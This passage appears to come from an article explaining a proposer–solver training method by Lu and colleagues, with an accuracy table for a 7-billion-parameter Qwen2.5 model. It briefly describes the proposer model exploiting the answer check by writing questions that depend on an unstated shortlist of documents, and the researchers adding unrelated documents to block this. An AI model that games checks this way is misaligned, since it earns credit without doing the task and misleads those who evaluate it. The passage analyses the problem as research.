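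The proposer can also exploit this difference. Suppose it has retrieved five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The five documents answer the question, but a solver that can search the whole collection cannot know which five people it refers to. To block such questions, Lu and colleagues add unrelated documents to the check, taken from other searches and never shown to the proposer. These documents may change the answer to a question that depends on an unstated shortlist, so the proposer does better with questions that identify their subject.

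The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The averages over seven question-answering benchmarks are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5% |
| No check on the questions | 42.2% |
| Check with the proposer's documents only | 46.9% |
| The same, with 1 unrelated document | 46.2% |
| The same, with 4 unrelated documents | 49.5% |
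| The same, with 7 unrelated documents | 45.3% |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing, even though the solver still had a known answer for every question. The benefit of adding unrelated documents is less clear. Adding four raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but adding one or seven lowered it, which looks more like variation between runs than a steady trend. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to confusion during the check. A model confused by irrelevant pages will fail good questions as well as bad ones, so a stricter check again leads to false rejections.

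The check can also pass a bad question if the model already knows the answer. A language model can name the author of a famous novel without the documents, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the documents support it. Asking the same question without any documents would expose some of these cases, but it would require another round of attempts for every question.
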